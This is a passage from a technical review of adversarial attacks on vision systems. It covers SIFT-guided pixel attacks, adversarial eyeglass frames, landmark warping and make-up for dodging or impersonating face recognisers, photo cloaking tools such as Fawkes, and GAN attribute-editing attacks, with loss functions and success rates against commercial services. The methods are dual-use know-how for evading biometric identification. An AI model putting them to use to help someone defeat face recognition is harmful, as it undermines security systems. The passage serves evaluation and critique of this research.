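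The reply is mistaken because SIFT's invariance applies to finding keypoints, not to fooling the classifier. SIFT can find the same spot after an image is enlarged or rotated, but altering that spot may not mislead the classifier again. The classifier's error depends on pixel values, which change when the image is printed and photographed. The attack also does not use the keypoint's orientation and descriptor, which SIFT needs to match a spot after rotation.

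The photographs show that one printed example survived some changes of viewpoint, but not how often this happens or whether SIFT was the reason. The wrong label also varied between photographs, so an attacker who needed a particular label would probably have failed. A proper test would print many images from both the SIFT-guided attack and a search without keypoints, with the same number of altered pixels in each, and photograph both sets from the same positions.

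### Attacks on SIFT matching

Other researchers attack SIFT itself. Image search engines can use SIFT to recognise copies of a picture, and forensic tools can use it to detect when someone has copied one part of a photograph and pasted it over another. Both compare descriptors, so an attacker can try to remove the keypoints that would match or insert misleading ones.

The attacker can remove a keypoint by slightly smoothing or altering the area around it until the spot no longer stands out from its neighbours. This can fail if the edit creates a new keypoint nearby. Removing too many keypoints can also reveal the attack, because a detailed area with no keypoints looks suspicious. The attacker can insert a keypoint by adding a faint light or dark spot, which can hide a removal or produce a false match.

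These attacks start from the same keypoints as Wicker and colleagues' method but target matching programs instead of image classifiers. Smoothing away a keypoint may defeat a matching program without changing the classifier's label, while a single white pixel that changes the label may leave enough other keypoints for matching to work. An attack's success rate against SIFT matching therefore doesn't predict its success against a classifier.

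There is little sign of new keypoint-guided attacks on classifiers since 2020. One reason may be that a faster method can succeed by changing fewer pixels. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, L0-TRE, which also minimises the number of changed pixels, needed fewer than the SIFT-guided game on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. L0-TRE took about a quarter of a second per image or less, while the SIFT-guided game took 12 seconds on MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10.

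More recently, *SIFT-Graph* (2025) used SIFT to help defend classifiers against attacks. It builds a graph from an image's keypoints and descriptors, on the grounds that descriptors change less than a deep network's internal responses when someone perturbs the pixels. That may hold for random noise or for attacks aimed only at the network, but an attacker who knows about the defence could also target the keypoints. Tests of the defence should therefore include attacks that remove and insert keypoints.

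## Altering faces with accessories, landmark shifts and make-up

Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, a deployed face recogniser usually has to handle people who were not in its training data. It therefore compares photographs instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, which changes what an attacker has to achieve.

### How a recogniser decides

A face verifier decides whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into a face embedding, a list of numbers (128 of them in OpenFace, an open-source recogniser). Training gives photographs of the same person similar embeddings. The verifier measures how similar two embeddings a and b are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

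similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier declares a match if the result reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator compares many pairs of photographs of different people and picks a value that only a small share of the pairs, such as 0.1%, reach. This share is the false-match rate.

The right false-match rate depends on the task. At 0.1%, one stranger in 1,000 would pass as a given person. If a system used the same threshold to search a gallery of 1,000 people, and the comparisons were independent, a stranger would match at least one of them 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1,000).

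In this invented example, embeddings have only two numbers, the enrolled photograph's embedding is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.36.

| New photograph of the same person | Embedding | Similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (8, 15) | 0.47 | Match |
| Altered | (5, 15) | 0.32 | No match |

A drop of 0.15 is enough to dodge recognition here. If the unaltered photograph had scored 0.80, the same drop would have left it well above the threshold. An attack therefore looks stronger when the test uses pairs that barely match before any alteration, such as photographs taken years apart.

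The choice of threshold can also decide whether an attack counts as a success. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) gives two thresholds for the recogniser ArcFace at a false-match rate of 0.1%: 0.36 in some examples and 0.28 in the experiments. One altered face scores 0.33, so it evades recognition at 0.36 but still matches at 0.28. A tester should report the threshold along with the photographs used to set it.

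### Dodging, impersonation and closed sets

To dodge a verifier, an attacker must lower the similarity with their own enrolled photograph below the threshold. To impersonate someone, they must raise the similarity with that person's photograph above it. In the example, dodging requires a drop of just over 0.11, while impersonation requires a gain of 0.31 if the similarity to the victim starts at 0.05. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier.

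Deb and colleagues tested both dodging and impersonation with their own attack, which makes faint pixel changes. Against ArcFace, dodging succeeded in 64.5% of comparisons but impersonation in only 24.3%, even though they allowed larger changes for impersonation.

Many published attacks instead target a closed-set classifier, which gives a probability to each person on a fixed list and outputs the most probable one. Such a classifier is usually easier to fool than a verifier, where the altered face has to cross a fixed threshold. The classifier matches every face to someone on the list, so a dodger only needs one other person's probability to exceed their own. An impersonator has to look more like the victim than like anyone else on the list, but not necessarily very much like the victim.

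In a closed-set classifier, successful impersonation is also successful dodging, because the classifier gives only one name. A verifier, however, can match the same face to both the attacker and the victim. For example, if the attacker's enrolled embedding is (1, 0) and the victim's is (0, 1), an altered face with the embedding (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the attacker and 0.8 to the victim, so it matches both if the threshold is below 0.6. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that most faces made by earlier impersonation attacks fail to dodge in the black-box setting. A tester should therefore measure impersonation and dodging separately.

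### Eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, put adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames, which a person can wear without attracting much attention. Their main attack is white-box and targets closed-set classifiers. For impersonation, it looks for frame colours r that minimise:

Σ_x J(F(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over many photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one pose or expression. As before, J is the cross-entropy loss, F is the classifier and t is the target, here a person. For dodging, the attack instead raises the loss for the wearer's own name. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ balance the three terms.

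TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ_ij √((r_ij − r_i+1,j)² + (r_ij − r_i,j+1)²)

A frame in one plain colour scores 0, and a fine checkerboard scores high. Keeping this term low makes the pattern look more natural and easier to photograph accurately, since cameras capture sharp differences between adjacent pixels poorly. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances to all the colours in a printable set, so a pixel that exactly matches any of them scores 0.

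In digital photographs, the frames made all three classifiers misidentify the person every time. Impersonation also succeeded every time against the classifiers that could recognise 10 and 143 people, and 91.7% of the time against the one that could recognise 2,622.

For the physical test, three members of the team wore the frames. Each stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room with no outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly. The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts only impersonations in which the classifier's confidence exceeded a threshold. Sharif and colleagues chose this threshold so that the classifier still accepted about 92% of genuine photographs.

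| People known to the classifier | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each wearer had a different, randomly chosen target for each classifier, so the impersonation results may depend as much on the pairing of wearer and target as on the attack. The 30 to 50 photographs per session show the same person in the same frames, so they aren't independent trials. Three wearers are too few to estimate what share of people could dodge recognition. Even if only 37% of people could, all three would succeed about 5% of the time.

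Wearer C never dodged the smaller classifier with normal-sized frames, but he succeeded 80% of the time with larger ones. Sharif and colleagues suspect that this was because he was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs. The classifier may have learned to use glasses as a shortcut for identifying him, so that any glasses, including adversarial ones, made it more likely to give his name.

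### Frames from a generator

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later trained a generative adversarial network to design the frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. Training on real eyewear designs makes the patterns look ordinary, while gradients from the face classifier push the generator towards patterns that cause errors.

The researchers first tested ordinary glasses as a baseline. These initially let people dodge a classifier trained to recognise 143 people 26.9% of the time. After the researchers added pictures of people wearing glasses to the classifier's training data, the rate fell to about 5%. A classifier that used OpenFace embeddings still failed 22% of the time with ordinary glasses, but it had misidentified about 14% of its test photographs without them.

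The physical test again used three members of the team, but against four classifiers and with wider head movements. Wearing the new eyeglass frames, they dodged recognition in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. The older method failed completely only for the team member who had needed larger eyeglass frames in 2016.

The impersonation figures, about 70% against 31%, call for more caution. When the new method failed on a target, the researchers picked another target at random and tried again. They tried 22 targets to get results for 12 combinations of wearer and classifier. Counting the ten abandoned targets as zero would lower the new method's average from 68% to 37%. The older method's results cover only the final targets, where the new method had done well enough for the researchers to stop, so the comparison is probably biased towards the new method.

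Sharif and colleagues also varied the lighting from about that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Dodging still succeeded 96% of the time and impersonation 61%. The effect of head angle depended on the recogniser. For two classifiers based on the VGG face network, turning or tilting the head by ten degrees roughly halved the odds of success. For the two based on OpenFace, tilting the head up or down by ten degrees roughly tripled the odds. Testing from only one angle could therefore miss the angle at which a recogniser is easiest to fool.

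Transfer was similarly uneven. Digital frames made for the VGG classifiers let people dodge the OpenFace classifiers 63% and 88% of the time. Frames made for the OpenFace classifiers worked against the VGG ones only 10% and 12% of the time, about seven percentage points more often than ordinary glasses.

Attackers can sometimes use glasses that weren't designed for them. After training on photographs of 100 people, the method produced sets of ten digital eyeglass frames. More than 90% of the remaining people could dodge recognition by a 143-person classifier with at least one frame from a set. This matters for systems that allow repeated attempts, because an attacker could try each frame in turn.

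Later work studied what helps a black-box attacker, who can't see inside the recogniser. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognisers, found that accurate knowledge of the network's architecture helps much more than knowledge of its training data. A tester who must use a substitute model should therefore match the architecture first. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) fills the frames with face-like features made by a generative model. Its conclusions were consistent for verification and for identification, in which the system searches for the person among many.

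### Moving facial landmarks

An attacker can also change a face's geometry. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, start with a program that marks 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth and points along the jaw. The attack moves these landmarks and then warps the photograph so that the pixels between them follow smoothly. It chooses the movements f to maximise:

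J(F(x_f), c) − λ · (1/68) · Σ_i (Δu_i² + Δv_i²)

Here x_f is the warped face, c is the person's correct name, and Δu_i and Δv_i are the horizontal and vertical shifts of landmark i. The first term rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct name falls. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises large movements. At each step, the attack uses the sign of the gradient to move every landmark in the direction that raises the total.

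Moving landmarks independently can distort a face badly, so a second version of the attack moves them in five groups: the jaw, the nose, the mouth, and each eye with its eyebrow. It replaces the separate movements in each group with the shift and stretch that best fit them.

For example, suppose three points on a mouth have horizontal positions of 40, 50 and 60. The gradients would move them to 39, 56 and 61. The average movement is 2 to the right, and the best-fitting stretch is 10%, so the grouped attack puts the points at 41, 52 and 63. The mouth is slightly wider and further to the right, but its points are still evenly spaced.

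Dabouei and colleagues tested the individual and grouped versions of their landmark attack with white-box access to a closed-set classifier covering 10,575 people. The individual version fooled the classifier on 99.86% of photographs, taking about a tenth of a second per image, and the grouped version on 99.96%, taking about a quarter of a second. When limited to moving one part of the face, the grouped version succeeded 89% of the time with the nose and 49% with the jaw.

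Training classifiers to resist small pixel changes gave limited protection against landmark shifts. Classifiers trained with three versions of this method failed on 54% to 56% of faces when landmarks were moved individually and 62% to 67% when they were moved in groups. A simple pixel attack fooled the same classifiers only 16% to 19% of the time.

The attack did much worse in Deb and colleagues' tests on verifiers. They applied the grouped version to five recognisers at a false-match rate of 0.1%:

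| Recogniser | Comparisons in which the warped face failed to match |
|---|---|
| SphereFace | 29.5% |
| FaceNet | 23.3% |
| Commercial system A | 8.9% |
| Commercial system B | 5.1% |
| ArcFace | 3.4% |

Several differences could explain the gap. A verifier requires the similarity to cross a threshold, the attacker had no white-box access to most of these systems, and the two studies used different photographs. The figures include genuine pairs that would have failed to match without any attack, so the true effect on ArcFace may be even smaller than 3.4%. Deb and colleagues were also comparing the method with their own. Still, the results don't support expecting a success rate near 100% on a verifier.

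It is also less clear than with glasses that a warped face keeps its correct label. People are recognisable partly by the distance between their eyes, so moving the eyes far enough makes the picture look like a different person. Dabouei and colleagues didn't ask people whether the altered faces still looked like the originals. If people would say no, a recogniser that rejects the match is correct. Testers should show people the altered face next to another photograph of the same person before counting a failure.

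### Make-up

Make-up attacks change the colours of a face while leaving its geometry alone. Adv-Makeup (2021) generates eye shadow and blends it into the skin around the eyes. AMT-GAN (2022) copies a whole make-up style from a reference photograph onto another face. Later methods do the same with diffusion models. In outline, they all minimise a combination of three things:

L_makeup + L_appearance + λ · Σ_k [1 − similarity(F_k(x′), F_k(t))]

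L_makeup keeps the result close to realistic make-up, and L_appearance keeps the rest of the face close to the original. The last term makes the altered face x′ more similar to the target person t, as measured by several recognisers F_k. Using several makes the attack less likely to rely on a quirk of one, which should help it transfer to recognisers that weren't used to create it. A fair transfer test therefore leaves the tested recogniser out of the sum.

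Deb and colleagues say that the eye shadow from one such attack is conspicuous under close inspection. They also object that a human operator would probably notice printed make-up patches worn around the eyes. Being noticeable matters less when the attacker uploads a photograph to a website and nobody looks at it.

Ordinary make-up can also lower a person's similarity to their enrolled photograph, so a test of adversarial make-up needs a control with ordinary make-up, just as a test of adversarial eyeglass frames needs one with ordinary glasses. The control should match the attack in colour, coverage and strength, because comparing heavy adversarial make-up with a bare face would exaggerate the effect of the optimisation.

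### Protecting photographs from recognition

The same methods can protect people from unwanted recognition. Fawkes, a free program that University of Chicago researchers introduced in 2020, makes small changes to a person's photographs before they post them. If a company trains its recogniser on these "cloaked" photographs, the recogniser learns a misleading embedding of the person and may then fail to match their face in an ordinary photograph. Fawkes had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022.

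Fawkes makes changes that people are not supposed to notice, so its images aren't semantic adversarial examples. Make-up tools such as AMT-GAN serve the same purpose with visible changes. They are typically meant to make a user's posted photograph match somebody else, so that a search with it returns the wrong person.

Altering the stored photograph has a longer-lasting effect than altering a face at the camera. Dabouei and colleagues point out that someone who registers with an adversarial photograph may avoid recognition for as long as the photograph stays in the system. However, the operator has unlimited time to examine a stored photograph, whereas a camera system at a door must process a face quickly.

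People who want privacy are also at a disadvantage over time, because they have to choose a cloak before posting, while a company can keep the photograph and try again with every new recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this argument in 2021, after testing Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. They found that later recognisers could undo the protection of photographs cloaked earlier, and that a company with access to the cloaking tool could train a recogniser to resist it. Protection also weakens if the company has uncloaked photographs of the same person.

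Updating the tool only partly helps. The Fawkes team released version 1.0 in April 2021, but a new version can't change photos that a company has already collected. A better argument for cloaking is that even temporary protection can delay recognition and make it require more resources. That may be enough for someone who wants to avoid casual searches this year, but not for someone whose safety depends on staying unrecognised for a decade.

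Testers therefore need to report a protection rate with the test date and a list of the recognisers used. The most informative test is to rerun a fixed set of cloaked photographs whenever a new recogniser appears.

### Testing a current recogniser

The success rates above come from tests of recognisers between 2016 and 2023, so they aren't estimates for a system in use in 2026. A newer network may have been trained on far more faces with glasses and make-up, which should reduce errors from ordinary accessories. Its resistance to accessories optimised to fool it still has to be measured.

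The tester should set the threshold on unaltered photographs and keep it fixed, since adjusting it after seeing the attack would change both the attack's success rate and the false-match rate. If the deployed system compares a face with several enrolled photographs and accepts the best match, the test should do the same. A dodger's similarity score must then fall below the threshold for every enrolled photograph, while an impersonator needs to match only one.

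Digital tests are cheaper and can cover many more people, but they give the attacker exact control over the pixels. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 attacks and notes that light, distance and the camera limit what works in the physical world. It makes sense to screen many faces digitally, then have a smaller group of volunteers wear both ordinary and adversarial accessories under the conditions in which the system operates. The results should include the share of people who succeeded as well as the share of photographs, because even 1,000 video frames of one person are evidence about only that person.

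## Editing attributes with generative networks

In an attribute attack, a generative network draws glasses on a face or ages it, and the attacker sets only one number per trait, which controls how strongly the trait appears. This gives the attacker much less to adjust than in Sharif and colleagues' attack, where the attacker could choose the colour of every pixel on the eyeglass frames. Some later attacks keep the named traits but also let the attacker adjust thousands of other numbers, which makes the attacks more successful and harder to interpret.

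### How an attribute editor works

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) describes the editor as a function G(x, a) that turns an image x and an attribute vector a into a new image. Most of its tests use a Fader Network, whose encoder turns a photograph into a latent code and whose decoder turns the code and the attribute vector back into a photograph. During training, another network predicts the person's attributes from the code, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. If the code contains no information about glasses, the attribute vector alone determines whether the decoder draws them.

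In a Fader Network, 0 means that a trait is absent and 1 that it is present. Joshi and colleagues let the attack use any value from −3 to 3, so it can set a trait far higher than any label in the training data.

Joshi and colleagues' second editor, AttGAN, uses a classifier to check that the edited face has the requested traits and a reconstruction loss to keep everything else close to the original. It doesn't try to remove attributes from the latent code. They found its reconstructions more stable, so they could edit more attributes at once. They limited its attribute values to between −1 and 1.

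### One step with two attributes

The attack is white-box. It lowers the original label's lead over its strongest rival:

minimise max(0, f(x̃)_i − max_{t≠i} f(x̃)_t) over a, where x̃ = G(x, a)

Here f(x̃)_i is the classifier's score for the original label i, and t is any other label. The loss reaches zero when the original label no longer has the highest score. Joshi and colleagues print the two scores in the opposite order, which is almost certainly a mistake. In that order, the loss would be zero for every face the classifier labels correctly, so the search would stop without changing the face.

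Both networks keep their parameters, and only a changes. The gradient for attribute j combines the effect of each pixel on the loss with the effect of the attribute on that pixel:

∂L/∂a_j = Σ_p (∂L/∂x̃_p) · (∂x̃_p/∂a_j)

The first factor comes from the classifier and the second from the editor. For example, suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel image of a face "female" with a lead of 0.8, and the attacker can change glasses and age, which both start at 0.

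| Rate of change | Pixel near the eye | Pixel on the cheek |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, per unit of brightness | +2 | +1 |
| Brightness, per unit of glasses | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Brightness, per unit of age | 0 | +0.2 |

The gradient for glasses is 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.5, so adding glasses reduces the lead. The gradient for age is 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so making the face younger reduces it too.

Joshi and colleagues used the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam's first step moves each number by about the learning rate, however large its gradient is. The glasses value therefore rises to 0.01 and the age value falls to −0.01, which reduces the lead by 0.005 + 0.002, to 0.793. If the gradients never changed, the lead would disappear after 115 steps, with glasses at 1.15 and age at −1.15. But the gradients change as the face changes, so the attack recalculates them at every step. It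 stops when the label changes or after a maximum number of steps.

### What the edits achieved

The main target was a small convolutional network that labels faces as male or female. The faces came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The network's accuracy on unaltered test images was 99.7% according to the main text, but 95.6% according to the appendix. Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen test images. For comparison, they tried ten random attribute vectors on each face and kept the one with the highest classification loss.

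| Editor | Attributes | Accuracy after optimised edits | Accuracy after the worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one attribute | Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network, three attributes together | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| | Glasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
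| Three Fader Networks in a row | Glasses, then age, then nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| | Age, then nose shape, then eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With a single Fader Network, the classifier was right on 81% of faces after ten random changes to age, chubbiness and skin tone, but on only 1% after optimised changes to the same traits. The editor's reconstruction errors probably did little harm on their own, because otherwise accuracy under random edits would also have been low.

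A second classifier, which judged whether a face was young or old, was somewhat more robust. Its accuracy was 48–70% after optimised edits to one attribute, 7–28% after optimised edits to three attributes together, and 30–42% after three editors were applied in sequence. Random edits never reduced its accuracy below 68%.

### When random edits do better

With AttGAN and five attributes, random edits reduced accuracy to 32.8%, but the optimised search reduced it only to 70.4%. So for at least 37.6% of the faces, the optimised search missed a permitted edit that causes an error. The search may have got stuck at points where no small change to the attributes would lower the loss further, whereas random edits can jump past such points.

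This also changes how the last row should be read. When Joshi and colleagues added eyebrows as a sixth attribute, accuracy under optimised edits fell by about 30 points. Eyebrows may have contributed little to that drop, and the search may simply have worked better the second time, since random edits to the first five attributes had already caused more errors than the optimised search found with all six.

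A tester should therefore run both kinds of edit and combine the results image by image. The published figures for the five-attribute attack imply that between 3.2% and 32.8% of faces survive both, depending on how much the two sets of survivors overlap.

Joshi and colleagues also show edited faces that the classifier still labelled correctly despite severe artefacts. They ask whether requiring images to look natural might itself be a strong defence. The AttGAN results are a reason to doubt this, since an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

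### Traits that change together

An editing network learns from photographs in which some traits tend to occur together. If the older people in them wear glasses more often than the younger ones, the network may add wrinkles when it adds glasses. Such traits are called entangled, and Joshi and colleagues name entanglement as a key obstacle for their method. To train a Fader Network on several attributes, they needed deeper and wider networks and carefully tuned settings. Otherwise the networks were prone to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output.

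They avoided this problem by passing the face through several single-attribute editors in a row and optimising all the attribute values together. But each editor has to reconstruct the whole face, so errors build up and the result is blurrier.

The blur may have affected the results. Random edits with the sequence of glasses, age and nose shape reduced accuracy to 55.6%, but without a test of reconstruction alone, it is unclear how many of those errors came from the blur. The optimised search was also slightly less effective with either sequence than with the nose editor alone (18% and 20% accuracy, compared with 14%). A perfect search could have changed only the nose and left the other traits nearly unchanged, so the search over three attributes probably missed some errors.

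Entanglement matters most when a trait is linked to the label. If a network also makes the jaw heavier when it changes the shape of the nose, people may start to see a woman's face as a man's, and the classifier's new answer would be right. Both AttGAN attacks could also add a moustache, which would directly change many people's answer. Joshi and colleagues don't report asking people to label the edited faces, so some of the errors they count may be reasonable answers.

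A tester can measure entanglement before running an attack. They change one attribute in steps, hold the settings for the others fixed, and have people or separate classifiers rate every attribute at each step. If adding glasses also makes faces look ten years older, an error after that edit could be due to either change.

### Two weak points in the comparisons

Joshi and colleagues write that attacks on one attribute are more powerful than attacks on several, but their results for Fader Networks show the opposite. Their explanation, that more freedom should make an attack more effective, also contradicts the claim. They most likely swapped the two terms by accident, but the sentence is also in the published version, so it could mislead anyone who quotes it.

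A more serious problem with the comparison is that the limit on the pixel attacks was too loose. Joshi and colleagues measured the largest pixel change made by their best attribute attack, 1.74, and gave the norm-bounded attacks the same limit. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible change is 2. With a limit of 1.74, an attacker can replace a woman's face with a slightly faded copy of a man's photograph, in which every pixel is within 0.26 of its value in that photograph.

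An attack with that much freedom should succeed almost every time, and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0%. But PGD, a standard attack that takes many gradient steps, left accuracy at 26.2%, and FGSM, which takes only one, left it at 91.6%. Replacing every face with the same grey image would also stay within the limit, and it would lower accuracy more than FGSM did unless more than nine in ten of the faces had the same label. PGD and FGSM were probably badly tuned for such a large limit, so the results don't show that attribute edits are stronger than PGD.

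### A bound that grows with the number of attributes

Joshi and colleagues used a simpler problem to study how the number of attributes affects an attack. They made 500 images of 10 × 10 pixels by adding noise to ten handwritten digits, and trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Instead of using an attribute editor, the attacker could add any mixture of k fixed patterns to an image. The network's accuracy fell as k increased.

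Joshi and colleagues also tried an attack that rescales k components of the image, which they consider closer to what an editor does. At every value of k, it was weaker than adding patterns. Setting negative values in the result to zero weakened both attacks further. They call this surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

Their theorem covers an even simpler case, with two classes of images scattered evenly around two opposite centres and a linear classifier, which adds up the pixel values with fixed weights and checks the sign. Grouping some of its terms, it reads:

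error rate ≤ exp(−(m − k·c)² / (2σ²)), if m ≥ k·c

Here m is the distance from each class's centre to the classifier's boundary, and σ is the spread of the images around the centre. k·c is an upper bound on how far k patterns can push an image towards the boundary. The value of c is ‖U‖_{∞,1} · ‖ŵᵀU‖_∞ · ε, where U contains the patterns, ŵ contains the classifier's weights, and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel.

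With m = 4, σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the bound grows quickly:

| Number of patterns k | Error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 13.5% |
| 6 | 60.7% |
| 8 | 100% |

(The table keeps c fixed, although in general it depends on the patterns and so may change with k.)

The supplement to the published *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* states the theorem with √k instead of k, but its proof ends with k. The square root would be correct if the second norm in c were an ℓ2 norm. The supplement uses an ℓ2 norm in the theorem's condition but not in the bound.

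The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error rate, so it doesn't prove that more patterns cause more errors. The true rate could stay near zero while the limit rises to 100%. Adding attributes, like widening the range of a single trait, can't make a perfect search less effective, though it may make a real one less effective.

The linear model also leaves out most of what makes an attribute attack different. It adds the same pattern to every photograph, whereas a real editing network places glasses over each person's eyes. It also has a straight decision boundary, while a real classifier's is curved. Finally, the theorem limits pixel changes, and semantic attacks are designed to work without that limit.

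### Blending the features of two faces

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, start from the same kind of edit but give the attacker far more to adjust. Their editor, StarGAN, computes one feature map for the original face and another for the same face with one attribute changed, such as blond hair instead of black. The attack blends the two maps, and the decoder turns the blend into an image:

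f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry in the map has its own blending weight, between 0 and 1. For an invented map with four entries, the blend might look like this:

| Entry | Original | Edited | β | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |

A single weight for the whole map couldn't produce this result, because the first entry needs a weight of 1 and the third needs a weight of 0. The second entry stays at 3 at any weight because the edit didn't change it. The edit therefore still limits the attacker, but only where it doesn't change the features.

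The real maps are much larger. For street scenes, Qiu and colleagues used maps with 16 × 16 positions and 1,024 channels, so β has 262,144 entries. The images have 256 × 256 pixels with three values each, for a total of 196,608. The attacker can therefore adjust more numbers than an attacker who changes pixels directly, even though the attack nominally changes only one attribute.

To impersonate someone, the attack minimises:

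max(κ, distance(x*, target)) + λ · L_smooth(β)

The first term falls as the altered face's embedding gets closer to the target person's, until the distance reaches the chosen match threshold κ. The second term penalises differences between neighbouring weights, so β tends to form smooth patches.

### Results on face verification

Qiu and colleagues attacked four face verifiers with photographs of 1,280 people, making 17 versions of each face, one per attribute. They tested blending features at different layers on one verifier, and the best layer succeeded for every face at a false-match rate of 0.1%. Blending the old and new attribute vectors with a single weight succeeded between 0.08% and 0.31% of the time across the four verifiers.

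The 100% figure is the share of faces for which at least one of the 17 versions matched the target. At a stricter false-match rate of 0.01%, this share stayed at 100%, but the average version succeeded only 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the verifier. All 17 versions succeeded for between 20% and 67% of faces.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the edited faces before optimising the blend, which many papers on attribute attacks don't do. At most 0.31% of faces matched the target, even when a match with any of the 17 edits counted, so changing hair colour or skin tone alone almost never caused a false match. The optimised weights caused nearly all of the successes, but it is unclear whether they worked through the visible trait or through fine detail hidden in it.

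At the stricter threshold, edits to pale skin and glasses succeeded more often than edits that opened the mouth or arched the eyebrows. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the verifiers are more robust to local changes in shape than to changes in colour. However, making skin paler changes most of the face, so the attack can blend more features than it can in a small edit around the mouth. A fair comparison would give each attribute the same area to change.

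### Transfer and online services

The choice of κ had a large effect on transfer. Qiu and colleagues made images for one ResNet-101 verifier and tried them on three others:

| False-match rate when making the images | False-match rate when testing them | SemanticAdv | Carlini-Wagner pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 11% to 24% | 3% to 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 84% to 89% | 53% to 62% |
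| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% to 0.5% | – |

An image made for the stricter threshold passes the looser one by a wide margin, so it can still succeed against a verifier that scores it somewhat differently. Without that margin, almost nothing transferred at the stricter threshold. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives both thresholds.

They then sent images to three commercial face verification services without using any queries to improve the images. They used an even stricter threshold for these images than in the table above.

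| Service and threshold | Unaltered faces | Edited, not optimised | Best pixel attack | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, 0.1% false matches | 2.0% | 4.2% | 56.1% | 67.7% |
| Face++, 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 33.7% | 48.2% |
| AliYun, 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| AliYun, 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Microsoft Azure, match likelihood of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 12.0% | 15.6% |

SemanticAdv did best in every row, although on AliYun at the stricter threshold its lead was only 1.5 points. These rates are for the services as they were around 2019.

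People tended to prefer the original faces to those with visible changes. Qiu and colleagues showed people an original and an altered face for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. People chose the SemanticAdv face 39% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner face 30% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell which was better. With images made for the looser threshold of 0.1%, they chose the SemanticAdv face 45% of the time.

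Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier to resist small pixel changes, and it kept 46.7% accuracy against PGD but only 10% against SemanticAdv. This result sounds widely applicable but rests on very little data. The classifier recognised only ten people, and all the reported accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 photographs. If so, it classified 14 photographs correctly under PGD and 3 under SemanticAdv.

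### Landmarks and street scenes

Qiu and colleagues also attacked a network that locates facial landmarks. In one task, they tried to rotate the eye landmarks by 90 degrees. The average distance between the predicted and intended positions, relative to the size of the face, fell from 28.0% to 8.6% when the edit added glasses, but only to 23.4% when it arched the eyebrows.

In the other task, Qiu and colleagues tried to push every landmark out of a box in the middle of the picture. They define their measure as the share of landmarks outside the box, which the attacker wants to raise, but their table says that lower values are better. Adding glasses reduced the reported figure from 46.0% to 7.5%. The attack succeeded in moving landmarks out of the box if the table actually gives the share still inside, but under the printed definition it would have moved landmarks into the box.

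For street scenes, they treated the layout of the scene as the attribute and inserted an object near the one they wanted to hide. In one example, the target, a segmentation network, missed a pedestrian after the attack added a car nearby. In another, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. Joshi and colleagues show examples in which a classifier mistook cars for traffic signs or trucks after AttGAN changed the apparent time of day. Both papers show that the methods can work outside portraits, but neither gives a success rate for these scenes.

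### Adding noise to several attributes at once

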